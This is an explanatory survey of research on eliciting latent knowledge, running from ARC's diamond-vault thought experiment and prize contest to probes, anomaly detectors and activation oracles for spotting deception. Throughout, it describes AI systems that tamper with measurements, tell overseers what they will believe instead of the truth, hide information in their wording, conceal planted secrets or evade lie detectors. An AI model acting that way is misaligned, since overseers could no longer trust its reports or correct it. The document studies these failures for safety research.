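The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, so they give the direct translator no advantage. Where the data contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies them, while the translator's correct answers are marked wrong.

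To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues supposed that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, where each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The predictor's net might have one variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching value. The simulator reasons within the person's net, using only the actions and the footage.

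### Which questions a reporter has to answer

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to plain questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a woman asks whether this is the chair she sat in a minute ago. The AI should answer yes, even though nothing in its description stays the same. If someone has since swapped the chair for an identical one, it should answer no. The AI doesn't have to explain viruses to people who think bad air causes flu, and it may attribute to chance any event whose causes people have no concepts for.

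They thought this narrow version might be enough for safety, because people could leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. A woman could use the reporter to check which possible versions of herself tomorrow would be fed, unharmed and living normally, and choose the one she would most trust to make the next choice. That version would choose another, and so on, with each one understanding more than the last.

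The narrow version would miss subtle manipulation. Suppose a person watches a ten-second advert, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips, and five years later she wants that too. Nothing along the way would have looked wrong to her. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tentatively suggests considering all the adverts she might have seen. After nearly all of them she would still dislike the paperclip plan, so the version of her that favours it should count for little. This requires the AI to say what would have happened if other people had acted differently, which might be an unsolved problem of its own.

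### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues developed his earlier cycle of proposals and failure stories into a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor reasons there.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
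5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, and has to find a new strategy if it isn't.

The breaker has to describe a consistent world and show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong.

The builder first tried to improve the data. In one attempt, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. If a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera software, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the case wrong. One that imitates an observer who checks all 100 would get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

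Another strategy was to have AI assistants teach people until those people understood as much as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate and amplification worked well enough to make such assistants honest. The breaker replied, much as Christiano did in objecting to amplification, that people may not have the resources to follow everything a trained network learns. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why.

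### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the data can't separate the two reporters, something else has to. Christiano and colleagues turned to regularisers, which are penalties on the structure of a model. Training then minimises

error + *λ* × penalty

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters make no errors on the training data, so training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty.

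#### Complexity

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. The translator therefore looks simpler, so a complexity penalty should favour it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The translator's complexity grows with the gap between human concepts and the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, but have learned to recognise moving objects from these counts. The simulator needs to store only how each kind of object behaves. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and if the objects are large enough,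 these patterns take more space to store than the human model.

#### Speed

A penalty on computing time might also favor the translator. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to work through the human model's reasoning from scratch. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to look at a large share of them to answer a single question, while the simulator's work does not grow with the predictor.

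The simulator would do worse than the direct translator if the training questions required very hard reasoning from the video. Such questions are difficult to find, because a problem like decoding an encrypted message could be equally hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a clever set of questions would work.

#### Where the reporter looks

Another idea was to penalize the reporter for every step of the predictor's computation that it relies on, because the predicted video comes at the end of that computation and only the simulator needs it. Suppose a thief leaves behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator needs the later steps that predict whether the screen will rip in view of the camera.

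The breaker imagined a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor has not determined whether there will be a theft, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point scores better than the translator, but is wrong whenever the thief steals the diamond.

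#### Consistency

The last strategy compares a reporter's answers across many situations, where the simulator's answers may form odd patterns. In one example, an AI's plan includes a step that repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. This step often corrupts the camera, but people don't know that. With the step in the plan, the predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond will appear safe, nearly always because of tampering. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally unlikely, at 1% each, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly between them:

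| Given the unusual step | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The vault really protects the diamond | 1% | 25% |
| Both happen | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |
| Both happen, if the two are unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

In the simulator's answers, the two events almost never happen together, although nothing in the vault connects them. This pattern arises because the simulator uses one event to explain away the other, and a penalty could target it.

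The breaker's reporter starts with the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious patterns disappear. It has to know where human expectations are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, this would take much less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues considered this argument "very far from watertight," and thought some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

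### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to act as the builder and propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 for any strategy that beat all the existing counterexamples, so that the breaker had to invent a new one. A promising strategy that ARC hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to defeat, could win $50,000. ARC also wanted the contest to teach people ARC's way of working. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* presented it to a wider audience as a game of getting an AI to "tell the truth" in a contrived situation.

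Some ideas failed because they would be too expensive. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant proposed forcing the predictor to use human concepts, but ARC thought the existing counterexamples already covered this. One reply to such suggestions was that restricting the predictor makes the whole system less competitive. If the reporter costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only a tenth of the predictor's cost, so it is cheaper to change the reporter.

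ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The final figures are in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The winning entries that ARC lists by type divide up as follows:

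| Idea | Winning entries listed |
|---|---|
| Train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalise a reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it | 2 |
| Require answers to change smoothly as the world changes | 1 |
| Use the reporter to make changes inside the predictor, then check the effects | 1 |

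The most popular idea relied on the reporter's answers containing information that isn't in the video. In a typical version, a second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from those answers, and the reporter gets a higher reward if the second AI succeeds. The simplest counterexample is a human simulator that hides information in its wording. Limiting the possible answers blocks this, but the reporter can still encode information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera can be one of these questions, and the reporter's answer to the most important question would then depend on the code and not on what happened.

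Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising abrupt changes in answers. Suppose a thief puts up the fake screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator's answers switch from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would favour the translator if small changes in the world always meant small changes in the predictor. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

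There is little sign that the contest changed ARC's direction. ARC reported that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It also said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. ARC may have already searched the area well, or the entrants may have thought alike because they had all learned the problem from one document. Answering a reader afterwards, an ARC researcher said that about nine months' work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed any fundamental obstacle, and put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

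### Objections to working on the worst case

In December 2021 Christiano had put that chance at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Critics worried less about these odds than about whether the method addressed the right problem.

Many machine learning researchers doubted that theory could make progress without experiments to correct it. Christiano and colleagues replied that the game gives quick feedback, since they can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. They also argued that models were still too weak to show some of the failures they cared about. But the game gives weaker feedback than an experiment, because people have to judge whether a counterexample succeeds. ARC also had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues thought this could wait, because every strategy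 so far had failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

Another objection is that real networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agreed, but saw no reason why a method that works on a messy network should fail on a tidy one. They allowed that messiness might delay failure, so that a method that breaks down on a Bayes net with a billion parameters might work on realistic models until they reach a trillion. Under a worst-case standard, that delay doesn't count in the method's favor.

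One reader argued that ARC's standard, which required a method to work for every possible model, ruled out the most promising solutions. Training data always fit many different models, so choosing the right one requires some assumption about how real models are built, and the standard didn't allow one. ARC replied that it would relax the standard if it found a counterexample showing that the original problem was impossible, or if it worked for a long time without progress. This explains why ARC persisted, but it doesn't answer the objection that the standard may be too strict even if nobody can prove it.

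Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But they worried that a method good enough for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reported experiments on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

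In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu also described what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. A human simulator wouldn't be expected to report tampering that people can't see, so a lone warning would probably come from a reporter that had learned something closer to translating what the AI knows. They were pessimistic that this would work on large models that carry out their own searches or learning internally. They hadn't studied such models closely, and couldn't say whether the mismatch between human and machine concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

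### From reporters to reasons

Christiano and colleagues put the approach they were probably most excited about in an appendix. The two reporters, the translator and the simulator, can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will usually still be there at minute 11. The predictor might represent the diamond's presence at each minute with a separate neuron, and the two neurons might be strongly connected. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose this connection, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find believable.

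If researchers could write down the reason for a pattern of answers, they could train for a reporter and a reason together, preferring reasons that are simpler or that depend more on the predictor than on the reporter. According to the appendix, this idea is vague, and nobody could yet say exactly what a "reason" is. Running the model on many inputs shows that a pattern holds, but this is the least informative kind of reason. A better reason would break the pattern down into smaller relationships inside the network, such as the connection between the two neurons.

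Turning this into mathematics became the main project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By late 2022 ARC described a problem in formal but fallible reasoning, how to formalise the presumption of independence, as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. An argument based on it can explain a network's behaviour without proving it. ARC came to call these heuristic arguments or heuristic explanations.

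*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a later overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described most of the approaches in the 2021 text as alternatives ARC was no longer pursuing. It said a few were somewhat related to heuristic explanations, but did not list which approaches belonged to either group. The main post-2021 publications it covers deal with heuristic explanations, hidden backdoors in models and the probability of rare outputs. None of them develops the penalties on complexity, speed or the parts of the predictor a reporter relies on.

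ELK remained one of the problems the new work was meant to solve. The proposed method was mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that look normal but were produced by a different internal mechanism than usual. In ordinary cases, the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. If a thief puts up a screen showing a diamond, the predictor still expects the camera to show one, but an explanation of the ordinary cases may no longer account for that prediction. The system can then raise an alarm without a reporter having to describe what happened.

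## Latent knowledge and anomaly detection research outside ARC

While ARC worked on ELK on paper, other groups looked for latent knowledge in existing language models. They could measure how well a method worked on questions whose answers they knew. These experiments addressed the easier, average-case version of the problem, because they tested methods on particular models and data, whereas ARC required a method to work for every model that the breaker could describe.

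### Contrast-consistent search

Much of the later work responds to a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) as a way to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. They cite the ELK report but describe ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one that they could study with current models.

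At each layer, a network turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and researchers normally train it on examples with known answers. CCS does without known answers and uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
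2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could just detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to give each text a probability of being true. Call these *p⁺* for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* for the "No" text.

Training minimises the average over all questions of

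[*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*)]² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises answers near 0.5.

| *p⁺* ("Yes") | *p⁻* ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
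| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe in the last row assigns a fairly high probability to the claim that cats are not mammals, yet it has the same loss as the probe in the first row. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one, though they also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels.

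"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten question sets, covering film reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. Its averages exclude one model that had been trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels.

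In an experiment that comes closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS, reading the same model's activations, stayed above 82%. But most of the other models were unaffected, and a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the extra text may just have confused UnifiedQA. They didn't test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

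### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom later developed MONA, argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss doesn't select for knowledge. They started with a short proof. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "z", let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p⁺* = *h* and *p⁻* = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. A probe that detects the letter "z" therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

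This proves that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find them. A simple probe may not even be able to detect the letter. The probe that training finds depends on what is easiest to pick up from the activations, so they investigated what that was.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, read film reviews, and the probe was meant to learn whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance. The simpler methods learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

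In a version closer to real data, each text mentioned at random that "Alice" thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics, but the simpler methods stayed accurate.

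The probes that learned Alice's opinion resemble ARC's human simulator. ARC's penalties on complexity and computation time assumed that the simulator would have to do its own modeling of human reasoning. But if a language model already represents what various people believe, a probe can read off those beliefs as easily as it reads off the truth. Farquhar and colleagues cite the ELK report and expect this difficulty to persist in more sophisticated methods. Other people's beliefs also tend to be consistent, so more consistency rules won't single out the model's own.

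The paper notes that the Alice experiments may give only limited support for this, because the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" near the end of the text matched the one in Alice's opinion, which requires no concept of Alice.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) responded by normalising clusters of activations separately, so that distracting features stand out less when the search for knowledge begins. This works better for a distracting word like "Banana" than for the beliefs of the character Alice, which have the same structure as knowledge. The alternative is to train probes on labelled answers, but nobody can supply correct labels where a system knows more than people do. Farquhar and colleagues didn't claim to know whether this problem was worse than those of unsupervised probing.

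### Models trained to answer wrongly

Testing a probe on false answers requires a model that has latent knowledge of the right answer but gives the wrong one. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, built 96 such models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* describes this work as an extension of ARC's approach in the ELK report.

Researchers fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition questions with "Bob" in the text, for example, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so for 35 + 48 they would reject 83 and accept 93.

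The most demanding test had the same structure as the ELK problem. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, where people could check the answers, and then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Alice might have learned to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say, which are the same for Alice but differ for Bob.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then asked how much of the distance a probe covered between Bob's unreliable answers and Alice's reliable ones:

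share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (Mallen et al., 2023) finetuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether linear probes on the models' activations could recover the correct answers. On questions harder than those used to train the probes, the models' own outputs had an AUROC of 0.53 with Bob in the prompt and 0.87 in truthful contexts. The best probe scored 0.79 with Bob in the prompt, recovering about three quarters of that gap. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. The models still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one.

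The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer that carried nearly all the signal. This rule worked in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work in others.

CCS did worse than probes trained on labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when trained on all the questions, including those nobody was supposed to be able to label. This is a serious weakness, because unsupervised methods are meant to be able to learn from such questions. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions also cut the share CCS recovered from 67% to nothing, while the best supervised probe fell from 87% to 83%.

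This is encouraging for the ELK report's suggestion that a reporter trained on easy questions might plausibly answer hard ones honestly. But the researchers created the false answers by lightly adjusting models that already knew the right ones, and the truth may be easy to find because so little changed. When they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, the best probe's share dropped from 76% to 69%. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules that no overseer believes. The experiment shows that a probe can separate the truth from a model's output, which is easier than separating it from what a human observer would think.

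### Tampered measurements

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote a program based on ARC's diamond example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a Python list containing a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

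In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code has already faked the shine reading and the printed description. All three measurements look right, but the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements look right because the diamond is there.

The researchers gave each detection technique a trusted set, in which the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted set, in which some are wrong, with no labels showing which. The technique had to rank real positives above fake ones. They built three more datasets on the same plan, including one of computer programs and their tests. In one example, a program is supposed to add two numbers, and its tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. The program instead doubles the first number, so it passes both tests even though it is wrong.

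Roger and colleagues' best idea makes use of failed tampering. If the hardness reading is fine but the shine reading is not, it is clear that something odd has happened, but not what. They trained a probe to recognise such mixed cases and applied it to cases where every reading was good, hoping that successful tampering would look similar inside the model.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
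| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | What an auditor would learn from three checks | Three techniques beat the baselines, well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Rewritten texts | Whether the text shows three added properties | The probe for failed tampering beat the baselines, well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
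| Programs | Results of the tests | No technique improved on the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond dataset, writing in one place that the four techniques performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers and in another that none did. Every technique failed on the dataset of programs, the most realistic of the four. That may be only weak evidence against the techniques, because the models could barely predict the test results and the data contained no strong traces of failed tampering.

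The benchmark is deliberately narrower than ELK. Roger and colleagues argued that tampering may be easier to detect than arbitrary knowledge is to extract, because failed attempts leave evidence and because readings agree for a different reason when they have been tampered with than when nothing is wrong. They credit ARC with much of this reasoning and cite the ELK report. Christiano helped devise two of the techniques, including the probe for failed tampering, so the project, though outside ARC, was not independent of it. The researchers wrote all the tampering themselves, so the benchmark does not test the concern raised in the ELK report, that an AI system might try to get past the detectors.

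### Anomaly detection on the quirky models

EleutherAI also tried a less ambitious use of its quirky models, detecting when a model was answering as Bob without having to find the right answer. The researchers recorded how the outputs of the probes at every layer varied on Alice's easy questions. They then scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that usual pattern. If a single reading is normally 10, give or take 2, then a reading of 16 has a distance of 3. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many readings at once and allows for those that tend to move together. The scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

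This success had a simpler possible explanation. Every normal question contained the word "Alice", so a detector might have reacted to an unfamiliar name instead of an unfamiliar way of reaching the answer. EleutherAI later repeated the test with 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. The extra names made detection harder on most datasets, often much harder.

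They tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, with the best single result in brackets.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

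Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic and close to guessing on some other subjects, and no detector worked on every subject. Trying more detectors helped little because most activation-based detectors made the same distinctions. Detectors that estimated which parts of the network had affected the answer were somewhat more independent and occasionally did slightly better than chance where the others failed, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

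Some of the failures came from the experiments rather than the technique. Llama never properly learned Bob's mistakes on several subjects, so there was little to detect, though it did learn them for city populations and sentiment. The population questions were flawed in another way, because nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false. Detection was worse overall on the more capable model, which would be a bad sign if it were a trend, but Johnston and colleagues point out that two models are too few to establish one. They thought the technique might be useful in low-stakes settings but was not ready for high-stakes ones.

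The anomaly detection papers from outside ARC cite Christiano's 2022 essay on mechanistic anomaly detection but not the ELK report. Their detectors are meant to do what he proposed, which is to notice when a normal-looking output has an unusual cause, but they do it by looking for statistical outliers. ARC's method is to explain the normal cases first and then check whether that explanation still accounts for the new one.

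### Probes for deception

By 2025 much of the interest had moved from what a model knows to whether it is lying. A lie detector must establish what the model believes before it can count an answer as a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by language models, and each part establishes the model's belief differently. In one, a model has instructions to convince the user of something about itself that contradicts its established belief, such as that it is human. In another, researchers trained a model to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A denial counts as a lie only if a parallel test shows that the model knows.

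Probes trained to detect one kind of falsehood may not detect another. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea to the quirky models, training on examples of common misconceptions instead of deception, and got an average AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar fragility across models of four sizes. On clean data, probes separated deceptive from honest text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on unseen styles. But probes trained on deception in one subject didn't generalize to another, and a single direction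 in the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Earlier methods such as CCS look for a single direction that represents truth, and if Kumar is right, no such direction captures deception.

The near-perfect scores on clean data are a poor guide to how well a probe would work in use, because nobody can include every future style or subject in the training data. A detector can also fail when a model is optimised against it.

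*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) considers directions for knowledge alongside directions for the persona a model is playing, a distinction that the experiments with Alice blurred. *AgentDecept* (2026) studies agents that use tools and measures how they deceive under pressure. Both papers, like the rest of this line of research, address the average-case version of the problem. Lie detection is also narrower than ELK, because a system can know something its overseer doesn't without having said anything false about it.

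### Secrets and hidden objectives

In another group of experiments, researchers give a model something to hide and an auditor looks for it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals, for instance by translating intermediate-layer activations into the words they would lead to.

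A second paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), compared the two approaches on harder secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One writes replies that fit a female user but, when asked, denies knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret with the help of each technique. In every setting, the most effective techniques wrote the opening words of the secret-keeping model's reply and let it continue, and the secret came out in the continuation. These techniques didn't require looking inside the model.

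That is a mixed result for ELK. A simple method can expose a secret, so auditors should try it first. But the result also suggests that these secrets weren't well hidden, since the models had learned to deny a fact when asked directly but revealed it when the conversation took another form. In ARC's example, there may be no prompt that elicits the truth about the diamond, because training never rewarded the predictor for putting that truth into words. The first paper mentions eliciting latent knowledge in its title, but both papers study knowledge that the researchers planted and could therefore check.

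For an auditor, working out a model's hidden objective is harder than recovering a single fact from it. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors on models whose beliefs the researchers have verified, cites a 2025 audit of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark that compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. A benchmark of planted behaviours allows a fair comparison of auditors, but it can't show whether an auditor would find an objective that nobody had planted, which is the case that matters under ARC's standard.

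### Models that read other models

The closest thing to ARC's reporter is now a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. LatentQA introduced the idea, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended it. Researchers run the model they are investigating on a prompt and insert its activations into a prompt for a second model, the oracle. They ask the oracle in plain English what the first model's goal is or what word it is hiding.

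An oracle can answer questions beyond those it was trained on, whereas a probe answers only one. *Activation Oracles* tested oracles on material very different from their training data. Even narrowly trained oracles often generalised well, and adding more varied tasks to the training steadily improved them.

This doesn't remove ELK's difficulty, because people can train an oracle only on questions they can answer. On other questions, it could in principle either describe what is in the activations or give a plausible account of what ought to be there, and in practice oracles do make things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies a common remedy, asking the same question several times and trusting the answers that agree, and tests whether the rate of agreement can serve as a probability. In oracles that the researchers had steered by altering their activations,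 stated confidence and correctness were almost unrelated. Checking for agreement also can't expose an oracle that gives the same false answer every time, a limit ARC would recognise.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training oracles on activations from models playing the Taboo game could give them blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them expert readers. An auditor using such an oracle could take its failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept was absent. The paper cites ARC's work on ELK as part of the motivation for reading activations.

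Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic published in 2026, use one component to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This closely resembles the most popular idea in ARC's prize contest, and it faces the same counterexample, in which a reporter hides information in its wording. Experiments can now investigate whether real systems do this, which wasn't possible in 2022.

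*Split Personality Training* (2026), which also cites the ELK report, trains a second persona inside the model being examined to reveal what the model knows, instead of using a separate reader. The rationale is that a model has direct access to its own internal states, and earlier studies found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. The obvious worry is that the persona shares weights with the model it is supposed to report on. ARC's reporter also shared the predictor's computation, and that was not enough to make it honest.

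### Unsupervised elicitation since CCS

The idea behind CCS has come back in a stronger form. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) adjusts a whole model instead of a small probe, and asks for much more than agreement between "yes" and "no". Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that make one another predictable:

1. The model labels every question itself.
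2. A program resolves contradictions, for example where the model has marked two different answers to one problem as correct.
3. The program divides the questions into groups, keeping related ones together.
4. For each group, the researchers train a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and that copy labels the group afresh. The program resolves any new contradictions.
5. The model trains on the new labels, and the process returns to step 3.

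According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind have matched the accuracy of models fine-tuned on correct labels. That is a large improvement on CCS, which fell about 12 percentage points short of its supervised ceiling. To explain why these methods work, the paper proposes defining coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers. The most coherent set of answers is then the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so searching for it amounts to preferring the simplest account of the data, as measured by the pretrained model.

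This relies heavily on pretraining. The paper argues that a pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of any practically available starting point. That guarantee concerns how well answers generalise from a given starting point, whereas ARC also lets the breaker choose the model. A breaker could describe a model for which learning from human writing had made a common human error simpler than the truth, so its most coherent answers would be wrong.

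Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS also applies here, since a consistent person's opinions predict one another. Requiring coherence across thousands of answers rules out "Banana" and "Shed" much more firmly than CCS did, because a random word doesn't help predict the answer to the next question. It is less effective at ruling out a coherent set of human beliefs, and comparing the answers with correct labels can't reveal this problem. Researchers can make that comparison only where people already know the right answers, and there a model that reports the truth gets the same score as one that reports what well-informed people believe.

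## Heuristic arguments, 2022 to 2024

From 2022, Christiano's plan at ARC was to distinguish honest answers from merely believable ones by how a network produces them. He needed a mathematical account of why a network gives an answer, and he tried to develop one from heuristic reasoning, which mathematicians use all the time but had hardly tried to formalise.

### Guessing without a proof

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians are confident that there are infinitely many, though nobody has proved it. The main example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is the usual argument that there are infinitely many.

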